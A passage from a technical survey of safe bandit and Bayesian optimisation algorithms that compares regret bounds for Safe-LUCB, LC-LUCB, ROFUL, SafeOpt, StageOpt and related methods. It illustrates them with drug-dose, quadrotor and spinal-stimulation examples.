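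With a limit of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, a best action exactly at the limit gives $\alpha=0.9/1.1\approx0.82$, so the learner loses at most 18% of the best achievable reward. If the best action has a safety gap of 0.1, $\alpha$ rises to 0.9. With a gap of 0.2 or more, $\alpha$ is 1 and caution no longer reduces the reward. When the gap is zero, $1-\alpha$ is at most $2e/c$, and it shrinks with the margin but never reaches zero.

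The $c$ in that last expression is the safety gap of the zero action, which has zero cost and is known to be safe from the start. This gap determines how large the regret of safety is while it lasts, and the safety gap of the best action determines whether that regret ever stops.

### Two rates for Safe-LUCB

If the gap of the best action is positive and the learner knows the gap, a random phase whose length grows only with the logarithm of $T$ is enough to bring $x^*$ into the estimated safe set. From then on, the regret of safety is zero or negative. The remaining regret comes from the random phase, which adds at most 2 per round, and from estimation error. Total regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as without a safety limit, and earlier lower bounds for the unconstrained problem rule out a better power of $T$.

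Amani and colleagues also describe a small change that makes the length of the random phase independent of $T$. The learner intersects all the confidence sets it has built so far instead of using only the latest. Once an action passes the safety test, it then stays in the estimated safe set permanently.

If the gap is zero or unknown, the length of the random phase involves a trade-off. After $T'$ random rounds, the margin for $x^*$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T'}$, and the learner may lose an amount in proportion to it in each of the remaining rounds. Apart from estimation error, the bound on total regret is

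$$2T'+C\,\frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}},$$

where $C$ depends on the matrix $B$, the limit and the noise. A longer random phase raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives $T'=(CT/4)^{2/3}$, and at that length the second term is twice the first. Both grow like $T^{2/3}$, which is faster than the estimation error, so total regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per round still goes to zero, but more slowly.

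For a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. These figures leave out the bounds' constants, which can be large. In the two-dimensional simulation from the previous section, with 100,000 rounds, the full regret bounds are about 7,700 when the learner knows the gap and about 75,000 when it doesn't. The learner that stalled in that problem had a regret of only about 25,000, so the second bound doesn't guarantee that the random phase reduces regret there. The actual regret would probably be much lower than the bound, because about 12,900 random rounds would add roughly 12,000 to the regret, and the best action would be available after that.

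A known gap also helps little if it is tiny. The random phase it requires has length proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, which exceeds $T^{2/3}$ once $\Delta$ falls below $T^{-1/3}$. With a million rounds, that happens at a gap of about 0.01, again ignoring constants. In a drug trial the best dose is often exactly at the limit, so only the slower rate applies. Amani and colleagues extend the faster rate to action sets that change from round to round, but only if the best action in every round has a positive gap.

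### What changes when the learner observes costs

In the example at the start of this section, the best dose was exactly at the limit, yet regret grew only like $\sqrt T$. That was possible because every patient near the best dose also provided a toxicity reading there. Suppose instead that the hospital can measure toxicity only in patients who receive 0.25. Each of these patients loses 0.375 compared with the best dose. After $n$ of them, two standard errors of the slope are $0.8/\sqrt n$, and every later patient receives about $0.625/\sqrt n$ too little. The total regret is about

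$$0.375\,n+0.625\,\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

With a million patients, the loss is smallest, at roughly 10,000, when about 8,900 of them receive a dose of 0.25. The learner that observes toxicity at every dose loses about 500.

Pacchiano and colleagues show that observing costs has the same advantage in general. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), has no random phase. In each round it builds the estimated safe set and plays the action in it with the highest optimistic reward. It multiplies the error bar on reward by $\alpha_r$, which makes it wider than the confidence set requires, and multiplies the error bar on cost by a smaller factor, $\alpha_c$.

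The wider reward margin makes up for the absence of the best action. Suppose the known safe action has reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$, the limit is $b$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the error bar on the best action is $w$. The proof goes as follows:

1. If the best action is outside the estimated safe set, the learner could still go a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it from the known safe action. As long as the confidence sets hold, $\gamma$ is at least $(b-c_0)/(b-c_0+(1+\alpha_c)w)$.
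2. This mixture earns less than the best action. The difference is $1-\gamma$ times the reward gap between the best action and the known safe action, and so at most $(1-\gamma)(1-r_0)$.
3. The optimistic reward of the mixture exceeds its real reward by at least $(\alpha_r-1)\gamma w$, because one error bar is enough to cover the estimation error and the rest is surplus.
4. If the surplus is at least as large as the shortfall, the mixture looks at least as good as the best action really is. The action that the learner plays looks at least as good as the mixture.

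Putting the value of $\gamma$ into the last condition makes $w$ cancel, which leaves

$$(1+\alpha_c)(1-r_0)\le(b-c_0)(\alpha_r-1).$$

Because $w$ cancels, one fixed value of $\alpha_r$ works in every round, however much the learner knows. Suppose the known safe action has reward 0.5 and cost 0.1, the cost limit is 0.3, and $\alpha_c=1$. Then $\alpha_r$ must be at least $1+2\times0.5/0.2=6$. If the safe action has cost 0.2 instead, its safety gap halves and $\alpha_r$ must be at least 11.

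In the first case, if the error bar is 0.1, the learner can go at least half of the way to the best action. If that action has a reward of 1, the halfway mixture earns 0.75. The surplus is $5\times0.5\times0.1=0.25$, which exactly makes up the 0.25 shortfall.

With this scaling, the regret of safety is never positive. The price is extra estimation error, since the learner now overestimates rewards by up to $1+\alpha_r$ error bars instead of two. The sum of the error bars still grows like $\sqrt T$, and the regret bound is of order

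$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{b-c_0}\right)d\sqrt T ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The safety gap of the best action doesn't appear, so the bound also holds when the best action is exactly at the limit.

The fraction in the bound measures how much harder the constraint makes the problem. The bound grows with this fraction, so Pacchiano and colleagues make a slip when they write at one point that learning gets harder as the fraction gets smaller. For a company whose current strategy earns 0.9 and is 0.2 below the limit, the fraction is 0.5. For a trial that starts from a zero dose with no benefit, also 0.2 below the limit, it is 5.

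If the learner doesn't know the reward and cost of its safe action, it has to estimate them first. This adds regret of order $(1-r_0)/(b-c_0)^2$ or $1/(1-r_0)$, whichever is larger, times a logarithmic factor. When there are several limits, the smallest gap between a limit and the safe action's corresponding cost replaces $b-c_0$, and the rest of the bound stays the same.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS, the Thompson sampling algorithm from the previous section, whose regret bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. One test used ten possible directions in ten dimensions and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret at every limit, and both algorithms did worse as the limit fell. But the best of the ten actions has a cost of about 0.42, so only the limit of 0.2 excludes it. At the other two limits, caution matters only until the learner has confirmed that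 this action is safe. A second test used the whole unit ball in five and ten dimensions, with random parameters and limits. LC-LUCB again did better, although it searched only along randomly drawn directions because an exact search of the ball would have been too hard. Each result in both tests is an average over only ten runs.

### Whether T^(2/3) is necessary without cost readings

The proof for LC-LUCB doesn't apply to the model of Amani and colleagues, where the learner sees losses but not costs. Pacchiano and colleagues say that their faster rate applies there only in special cases, such as when the action sets are convex and $B$ is the identity matrix. In that case, every loss reading is also a cost reading.

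The third and fourth steps of the proof fail for other matrices because they require the error bar on the best action's reward to be at least as large as the error bar on its cost. Without cost readings, the reward error bar depends on $\|x^*\|_{V^{-1}}$ and the cost error bar depends on $\|Bx^*\|_{V^{-1}}$. In the earlier example, a thousand plays of the action $(0.4,\,0)$ determined its loss almost exactly but left its cost about as uncertain as before. Scaling the reward margin by a fixed factor cannot compensate for a difference that keeps growing.

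The hospital that can measure toxicity only at 0.25 is in a similar position, because its good actions provide no information about their own safety. So $T^{2/3}$ is plausibly the best possible rate for some matrices. Amani and colleagues don't prove such a lower bound, and they list as an open problem whether their rate can be improved when the best action is at the limit.

### Lower bounds when costs are observed

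Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid all of the extra regret in their own model. For any algorithm there are reward and cost parameters for which its regret is at least

$$\max\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{8e^2},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21\,(b-c_0)^2}\right),$$

provided that $T$ is large enough. The first part applies without a safety limit too. The second part comes from the rounds in which the learner has to stay near its known safe action. To find out whether it may move away, it must measure costs to within roughly the safety gap $b-c_0$, which takes a number of rounds in proportion to $1/(b-c_0)^2$. Until then it loses up to $1-r_0$ per round.

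In two dimensions, with a million rounds and $r_0=0.5$, the first part is about 34. The second is only 0.6 when the safe action's gap is 0.2, but 238 when the gap is 0.01. If the gap is a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt T$ and $r_0$ is at most 0.5, the lower bound grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per round never goes to zero.

This lower bound is well below LC-LUCB's upper bound on regret. The gap multiplies $\sqrt T$ in the upper bound, but in the lower bound it appears in a separate term that doesn't grow with $T$. For a gap of 0.01 in the same example, the upper bound is about 102,000 and the lower bound about 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the square is the right power of the gap in their lower bound.

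The $\sqrt T$ growth seems unavoidable. Gangrade and Saligrama cite an earlier lower bound which implies that a learner with no violations must have regret of order $\sqrt T$, even when the bound is allowed to depend on the details of the problem. They contrast this with algorithms that tolerate small violations, whose regret can grow as slowly as $\log^2T$ when the action set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. In the single-drug example, a learner that may exceed the limit slightly can give doses that are a little too high. It loses no reward, and its errors, of order $1/\sqrt t$ per round, count as violations. A cautious learner has to stay below the best dose by a margin of that order in every round, and these margins add up to a loss of order $\sqrt T$.

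### Choosing a direction before a length

LC-LUCB fixes its reward scaling in advance, so it has to allow for the worst case in every round. ROFUL, the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, adjusts to the data instead. It picks the most promising action $\tilde x_t$ among those that might be safe, then shrinks it toward zero, the known safe action, to get a provably safe action $\gamma_t\tilde x_t$.

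The regret of a round again splits in two:

$$\theta\cdot(x^*-x_t)=\theta\cdot(x^*-\tilde x_t)+\theta\cdot(\tilde x_t-x_t).$$

The first part is ordinary estimation error. The best action $x^*$ is one of those that might be safe, so $\tilde x_t$ looks at least as good as $x^*$ really is. The second part is the loss from shortening. Since $\tilde x_t$ might be safe, its estimated cost minus the margin is within the limit, and its estimated cost plus the margin exceeds the limit by at most two margins. The same calculation as for Safe-LUCB then gives

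$$\gamma_t\ge1-\frac2b\,\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

Both parts are therefore in proportion to the error bar of the action that the learner actually plays, and each play reduces that error bar. With actions of length at most 1, Hutchinson and colleagues obtain

$$R_T\le K\,\beta_T\sqrt{2\,\ell\,d\,T},\qquad K=\frac2b\left(S_a+\|\theta\|\right),$$

where $S_a$ is the assumed bound on the length of the cost parameter and $\ell$ is a factor that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. This is again of order $d\sqrt T$, with the limit $b$ as the safety gap of the zero action.

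The paper also derives a bound for the approach with a fixed reward scaling, called GenOP. It has the same form, but with $K=2(b+S_\theta)/b$, where $S_\theta$ is the assumed bound on the length of the reward parameter. Suppose both assumed bounds are 1 and the real reward parameter has length 0.5. With a limit of $b=0.8$, $K$ is 3.75 for ROFUL and 4.5 for GenOP. With $b=0.2$, it is 15 for ROFUL and 12 for GenOP. ROFUL benefits when the user's bound on rewards is too loose but does worse when the limit is low.

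Their simulations partly support this. They ran 30 random problems with limits between 0.25 and 1, and another 30 with limits between 0.05 and 0.25. Each problem had ten possible directions. ROFUL had lower average regret in the first group. In the second, the averages were similar and GenOP's results varied less.

The regret falls further if one direction is clearly better than all the others. Hutchinson and colleagues define a reward gap $G$, the difference between the best safe reward and the best safe reward in any other direction. (It is not a safety gap, and it may be large even when the best action is exactly at the limit.) If $G$ is positive, the number of rounds in which ROFUL picks a wrong direction grows only like $\log^2T$. A learner that knows $G$ can run ROFUL until one direction has won often enough, and then spend the remaining rounds working out how far it may go in that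 direction. The bound becomes

$$\frac{d^2}{b^2G}+\frac{\sqrt T}{b},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The second term no longer depends on the number of dimensions, because the learner is now in the same situation as the trial with a single drug. It knows which way to go, and it pays only for its uncertainty about the limit.

This takes a very large number of rounds to produce a benefit. With two dimensions, a limit of 0.5, a reward gap of 0.2, noise of scale 0.1 and parameters of length at most 1, the bound on wrong choices over a million rounds is about 220,000. The first phase could last about 440,000 rounds.

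Hutchinson and colleagues also give an algorithm, Safe-PE (Safe Phased Elimination), for finite star-convex sets, in which the available actions form finitely many line segments from the known safe action. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Within a phase, it always plays the action with the largest error bar. At the end of the phase, it drops the directions with low estimated reward and extends the others as far as it can show is safe. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}/b^2$, and the number of directions appears only in logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions, $\sqrt{dT}$ is a tenth of $d\sqrt T$.

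However, Safe-PE's bound has an extra factor of $1/b$, so with a limit of 0.1, the problem must have more than 100 dimensions before this bound is better than ROFUL's, ignoring constants. Safe-PE also needs noise that is independent from round to round. In a simulation with ten drugs that could not be combined, ROFUL did clearly better than Safe-PE despite its weaker bound. Hutchinson and colleagues note that elimination algorithms in ordinary bandits also often do worse than algorithms with weaker bounds.

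### The price of faster computation

The algorithms with the best regret bounds are often impractical because computing the exact optimistic choice can be NP-hard. LC-LUCB avoids this problem on finite star-convex sets. Its optimistic reward is convex, so the maximum on each line segment is at an endpoint, and the learner only has to compare endpoints. For other sets, efficient algorithms have regret bounds larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Gangrade and Saligrama point out that this is true of all known efficient algorithms for linear bandits, with or without safety constraints.

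The table compares the bounds for ten dimensions and a million rounds. The numbers leave out constants, logarithms and the factor in the third column. In that column, $r^*$ is the reward of the best safe action.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Factor for the known safe action | Size for $d=10$, $T=10^6$ | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB | $d\sqrt T$ | $1+(1-r_0)/(b-c_0)$ | 10,000 | Easy on finite star-convex sets, otherwise hard |
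| ROFUL | $d\sqrt T$ | $1/b$ | 10,000 | Hard |
| Safe-PE | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $1/b^2$ | 3,200 | A comparison of directions, on finite star-convex sets only |
| Safe-LTS | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | $1/b$ | 31,600 | One convex problem with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | $1+(r^*-r_0)/(b-c_0)$ | 31,600 | One problem with linear constraints |

S-COLTS, Gangrade and Saligrama's sampling algorithm from the previous section, moves a noisy solution towards the known safe action. Its proof needs only some draws of the noise to be good, meaning that they lead to an action whose lost reward is no larger than its error bar. Each draw is good with some fixed probability. With a good draw, the learner either loses little reward or learns a lot. In other rounds, the proof bounds the loss using the last good draw, which on average was only a few rounds earlier. The total loss is therefore at most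 a constant times the sum of the error bars, plus the loss from moving towards the safe action.

The algorithm plays the safe action until it has estimated that action's safety gap, $b-c_0$, to within a factor of two. After that, it returns to the safe action whenever its error bar is too large compared with the gap. This adds regret of order $d^2(r^*-r_0)/(b-c_0)^2$, which hardly grows with $T$. A lower bound by Pacchiano and colleagues shows that the dependence on the squared gap is unavoidable.

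The advantage of S-COLTS is speed. Earlier efficient methods put the safety margin into the optimisation problem as a norm, which makes the constraint curved. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, it is not uncommon for such problems to take ten times as long as problems with linear constraints. They also become numerically harder to solve as data accumulate, because a successful learner plays mostly in one direction, which makes its data very uneven. In ten dimensions, even the efficient optimistic methods solve 20 of these problems per round, whereas S-COLTS solves one linear program if the action set has flat faces.

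The extra $\sqrt d$ in the regret bound of S-COLTS comes from the size of the noise. The proof uses random noise vectors of length $\sqrt{3d}$, which is about 5.5 in ten dimensions. Gangrade and Saligrama recommend length 1 in practice and report that it works well in their simulations, although the regret bound doesn't cover it. This change adds no safety risk, because the final test uses the full margin whatever the noise was.

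Gangrade and Saligrama also give two variants for learners without a known safe action. These can't avoid every violation, so their guarantees bound the total amount by which the learner exceeds the limit. One variant, E-COLTS, adds some rounds of forced exploration. Its regret bound still contains a safety gap, but the gap can be that of whichever safe action gives the best bound, even though the learner doesn't know which action that is. In simulations, Gangrade and Saligrama used forced exploration only when the noisy problem had no solution, and regret was still low.

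In round $t$, R-COLTS draws the noise a number of times that grows with the logarithm of $t$ and uses the draw with the highest predicted reward. Its regret and total violation are both of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, with no factor for a safety gap. An earlier algorithm has a bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, but choosing its action is NP-hard. The usual simplification would require solving $(2d)^{m+1}$ problems per round for $m$ limits, which is 160,000 problems for ten dimensions and three limits.

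## When cost is not a linear function of the action

A drone's position controller determines how sharply the drone tilts when it is off target. If the controller reacts too weakly, the drone drifts, and if it reacts too strongly, the drone swings back and forth until it crashes. The risk isn't a linear function of the controller's settings, so a learner can't predict it by scaling up a measurement from a gentler setting. Researchers usually assume only that similar actions have similar costs in such systems.

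### A cost curve with error bars

A Gaussian process turns this assumption into a statistical model. It treats the costs of all actions as jointly normal random variables, with strong correlation between the costs of nearby actions and hardly any between those of distant ones. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the costs of actions $x$ and $x'$. After the learner has taken some cost readings, the model provides an estimated cost $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every action, including untried ones.

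A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)},$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose $\ell=0.2$, and costs are on a scale where every action starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries one action and reads a cost of −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At an action whose covariance with the tested one is $k$, the estimate becomes $-k/1.01$ and the variance becomes $1-k^2/1.01$:

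| Distance from the tested action | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | −0.99 | −0.96 | −0.87 | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Estimate plus two standard deviations | −0.79 | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.95 |

If the cost limit is 0 and the learner allows a margin of two standard deviations, it can approve actions up to about 0.09 away from the one it measured. The reading provides almost no information about the cost of an action 0.5 away.

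The estimated safe set is now $\{x:\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)\le b\}$, which has the same form as the linear safety margin. The linear model is the special case with the kernel $x\cdot x'$.

Many of the guarantees don't require the cost curve to be random. They assume instead that a measure of its roughness, which depends on the kernel, is at most a known number $B$. This plays the same role as the bound $S$ on the unknown parameter in the linear model. With sub-Gaussian noise of scale $R$, the error bars then hold for all actions and all rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

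$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log\tfrac1\delta\right)} .$$

The number $\gamma_t$ is the largest amount of information that $t$ readings could give about the curve. For the squared exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, it grows only like $\log^{d+1}t$.

### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the algorithm on which most of the methods below build. In their problem, reward and safety are the same quantity. The expected reward $f(x)$ of every action must be at least a threshold $h$, which is a per-round constraint with cost $-f(x)$ and limit $-h$. The learner has a finite list of actions, a starting set of known safe actions and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the reward can change with distance. Each round of SafeOpt has five steps:

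1. Compute a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on the reward of each action. Combine them with the bounds from earlier rounds, so that the interval never widens.
2. Approve an action $x'$ if some already approved action $x$ satisfies $l(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Even if the reward fell at the fastest possible rate from $x$ to $x'$, it would still be at least $h$.
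3. List the possible maximisers. These are the approved actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound of any approved action.
4. List the possible expanders. These are the approved actions that would lead to at least one new approval if their reward turned out to equal its upper bound.
5. Among the actions on either list, play the one with the widest interval.

In the following example, the threshold is 0, $L=2$, and the available settings are 0.1 apart. The learner has approved four of them.

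| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.22 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | No | No |

SafeOpt plays 0.3, even though the reward there is certainly lower than at 0.5. If the reward at 0.3 is close to 0.24, the reward at 0.2 can't be much below 0.04, so the learner can count 0.2 as safe too. SafeOpt doesn't play 0.6, because no plausible result there would identify a better action or a new safe one.

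An optimistic learner would play 0.5 and have no reason to test 0.3, so it might never learn about the actions beyond it. Sui and colleagues saw this in simulations on a 50-by-50 grid of actions, using 100 random reward functions with 100 starting points each. An optimistic rule restricted to approved actions sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't test low-reward actions at the edge of the safe set. After 100 rounds, the best action SafeOpt had found was better on average than the optimistic rule's.

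When every interval on the two lists is narrower than $\varepsilon$, the learner can stop and return the action with the highest lower bound. With high probability, this action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that a safe learner can reach with that accuracy. But the guarantee requires a very large number of rounds. For 2,500 reachable actions, noise of scale 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the number is more than 430,000 multiplied by two further factors that grow with the complexity of the function. The error bars in the proof are also very wide, exceeding 200 standard deviations by the tenth round when $\delta=0.05$, even if the roughness bound and the information gain are both 1. The theorem shows that the method eventually works, but it doesn't explain the good results after 100 rounds.

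Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on existing film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi* and recommended four films that the user had rated above the threshold. An unconstrained algorithm's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below the threshold. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations. Results were similar with a model based on 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where the reward was muscle activity.

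### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use the method on a real robot. Their quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways within a five-second test. The controller calculated the desired tilt as

$$k_1\times\text{position error}+k_2\times\text{velocity},$$

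and the learner had to find the best values of $k_1$ and $k_2$. It could choose from 10,000 combinations between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive values that were certain to cause a crash. It started from −0.4 for both, which was stable but performed poorly. The score for each test penalised position errors, movement and strong control inputs.

Engineers rarely know the Lipschitz constant, so Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it from SafeOpt. Their version counts an action as safe if its estimated score minus two standard deviations is above the threshold. To find expanders, it adds an imaginary reading equal to an action's upper bound and checks whether any new actions would then count as safe.

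The safety threshold was 95% of the starting controller's performance. If it had been 100%, the known safe action would have had no safety gap, and the learner couldn't have approved any neighbouring values.

The learner ran 30 tests. The first few were close to the starting values, the next ones were further apart as the safe region grew, and the last ones clustered around the best values. The final controller moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly, and no test fell below the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian optimisation algorithm, which has no safety rule, would have started with an unstable controller, with both values set to 0.1, because the model was most uncertain there.

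This is good evidence that the method can work on a physical machine, but 30 tests can't establish a very low failure rate. If the tests were independent, a failure rate of 9% would still produce 30 successes in a row about 6% of the time. The threshold also applies to the performance score, not directly to crashes. Berkenkamp and colleagues expect controllers above it to be stable because unstable ones usually score much worse.

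### StageOpt and a patient with a spinal cord injury

SafeOpt looks for safe actions and good actions at the same time. This can be awkward when reward and safety are different quantities, such as grip strength and comfort, because the widths of their intervals are in different units. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang et al., 2018) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, StageOpt, fits one Gaussian process to the reward and one to each safety measure. In the first stage, it plays only possible expanders, always choosing the one with the most uncertain safety. In the second, it applies the usual optimistic rule to the actions it has classified as safe. The first stage needs no reward readings, so doctors could begin by asking a patient only about comfort.

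In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid of actions, the safety measures varied a tenth as much as the reward. StageOpt ended its first stage once the safe region had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 of the 100 rounds at the latest. It expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best actions sooner.

The team then used StageOpt to treat a tetraplegic patient. Over ten weeks, they ran 564 trials in which a 32-channel electrode stimulated the patient's spinal cord during gripping exercises. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, based on comparisons between patterns, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern. StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns. The doctors were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and from about trial 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the doctors' best choice.

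The safety result is encouraging, though it comes from one patient. The improvement in grip is harder to interpret. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's response to stimulation doesn't improve over time. If the patient recovered some function during the ten weeks, or got better at the exercise, later patterns would look better than earlier ones even if they were no more effective.

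### Choosing the most informative test

SafeOpt and StageOpt both choose the most uncertain action on a list, but resolving that uncertainty doesn't necessarily help the learner approve new actions. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure how much a test at one action $x$ would reveal about whether another action $z$ is safe. They use the entropy of the yes-or-no question "is $z$ safe?", which is highest when the probability that $z$ is safe is one half and zero when the answer is certain. The value of the test is how much it would reduce this entropy on average. In each round, their algorithm considers every pair of an approved $x$ and a possible $z$, and plays the $x$ from the most informative pair.

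Suppose $z$ has a 50% chance of being safe, and readings have noise of scale 0.1. One approved action has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.2 with $z$. Another has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. A learner that always tests the most uncertain action picks the first, but this removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about $z$ under Bottero and colleagues' approximation. Testing the second removes about 36%. If the noise at the second action were 1, the figure would fall to 6%, so choosing tests by how much uncertainty they remove also accounts for unusually noisy tests.

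The method needs no Lipschitz constant and works for continuous ranges of actions, but its guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the estimated safe set stops growing, the learner's estimate of the safety function inside that set eventually reaches any accuracy the user chooses. They don't prove that the set will include every action a safe learner could have reached.

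### Safe actions that the learner cannot reach

Suppose a machine has a setting $x$ between 0 and 1, its reward is $x$, its cost limit is 0.5, and its expected cost is

$$g(x)=0.5-0.4\cos(2\pi x).$$

The cost starts at 0.1, rises to 0.9 in the middle and falls back to 0.1. Settings from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1 are safe. The best safe setting is 1, but a learner that starts at 0 will never reach it.

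Suppose the learner can measure the cost of any approved setting exactly. The cost changes by at most about 2.51 per unit of $x$. At $x=0$, the cost is 0.4 below the limit, so the learner can approve settings up to $0.4/2.51\approx0.159$. At 0.159, the cost is 0.216 below the limit, which extends the approved range to 0.245. Further steps extend the range toward 0.25, where the cost reaches the limit. If the learner knows costs only to within 0.05, it can't get past about 0.23.

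More data from the first safe interval would not help. A second machine's cost could follow the same curve up to 0.5 and then stay at 0.9. Tests in that interval can't distinguish the two machines, so the learner can try settings above 0.75 with probability at most $\delta$, as with the company's untried notification strategy. If it never tries them, it earns at most 0.25 per round when it could have earned 1, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

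Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best *reachable* action, and the StageOpt paper warns that the method may miss a global optimum that lies in a separate safe region. A learner can have low regret against this benchmark and still fall far short of the global optimum. In the example, a learner that settled at 0.25 would have no regret against the best reachable action.

The problem doesn't arise with linear costs on an interval, because the safe actions then form a single interval. For other costs, whether it arises depends on what the learner knows in advance. If engineers knew that the cost curve repeats itself, they could use a kernel in which 0 and 1 have the same cost, and readings near 0 would show that 1 is safe. They could also supply a known safe action in the second interval. Losalka and Scarlett mention two other algorithms, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, which monitor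 a system while it runs and switch to a safe backup controller if it is about to violate a constraint. Switching may not be possible once a patient has received a drug.

### How monotonic costs connect the safe regions

Suppose the machine also has a speed $s$ between 0 and 1, and its cost is $s\,g(x)$. At half speed, the cost never exceeds 0.45, so every setting is safe. The learner can move from $x=0$ to $x=1$ at half speed and then accelerate. The two safe intervals at full speed are now parts of one connected safe region.

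In general, this works if the cost never falls as $s$ rises and $s=0$ is safe for every $x$, as Losalka and Scarlett assume for drug doses. For each $x$, the safe speeds then form an interval that starts at zero, and the learner can approach its upper end from below. If the cost is also continuous, every safe action is reachable.

M-SafeUCB is for problems where the goal is to get as close to the limit as possible, such as finding the maximum tolerated dose. For each $x$, it finds the highest $s$ whose upper cost bound is within the limit. It then plays the most uncertain of these boundary actions. It doesn't need a list of expanders, because every action at the boundary may extend the safe set. Over time, it finds the whole boundary to any desired accuracy. The bound for M-SafeUCB doesn't grow with the number of actions, whereas SafeOpt's bound grows in proportion to the number of actions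 it can reach.

The simulated trial used the toxicity function $1/(1+e^{-5da})$, where $d$ is the dose and $a$ is the patient's rescaled age, with a limit of 0.9. M-SafeUCB found the safe boundary almost exactly without giving an unsafe dose. SafeOpt did the same when it had the correct Lipschitz constant, but its regret tended to be higher and it took much longer to run. The function is convenient for testing the algorithm, but it models a drug poorly because it gives a zero dose a toxicity of 0.5.

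### Regret without linear costs

SafeOpt and StageOpt guarantee a good final answer, but they don't limit how much reward the learner gives up while finding it. Expanding the safe set may require many tests of poor actions, such as the setting of 0.3 in the SafeOpt example.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, model reward and cost as random draws from two Gaussian processes, and the learner observes noisy readings of both. They derive what they describe as the first regret bounds for this problem that grow more slowly than $T$. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, extends Safe-LUCB and keeps its two phases, starting with $T'$ random rounds.

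The bound compares the learner with the best action whose cost is at least $\varepsilon$ below the limit. In other words, it assumes a safety gap of at least $\varepsilon$ for the best action and ignores any better action closer to the limit. For kernels with finitely many underlying dimensions, such as polynomial ones, the first phase lasts

$$T'=\max\left(\frac{8\sigma^2\beta_T}{\lambda_-\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{8}{\lambda_-}\log\frac{m}{\delta}\right)$$

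rounds. Here $\sigma$ is the noise scale, $m$ is the number of dimensions, and $\lambda_-$ measures how much one random action reveals in the least tested direction. In this bound $\beta_T$ multiplies the variance, not the standard deviation. Total regret is at most of order $T'+\sqrt{T\beta_T\gamma_T}$. For a fixed gap and a polynomial kernel, this is $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

If the best action is exactly at the limit, choosing $\varepsilon$ involves much the same trade-off as in Safe-LUCB. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the first phase long, and a large one excludes good actions from the comparison. If the reward lost this way is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ again gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

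SGP-UCB can compete with the best action anywhere, including in a separate safe region, because it starts with much more information than SafeOpt. Its starting set of safe actions has to reveal every dimension of the cost function. A cubic polynomial in two variables requires at least ten suitable safe actions, and a cubic in five variables requires at least 56. For the squared exponential kernel, the required number depends on how accurately the kernel is approximated, and it grows rapidly with the number of variables in the action. A drug trial with one known safe dose could not meet this requirement.

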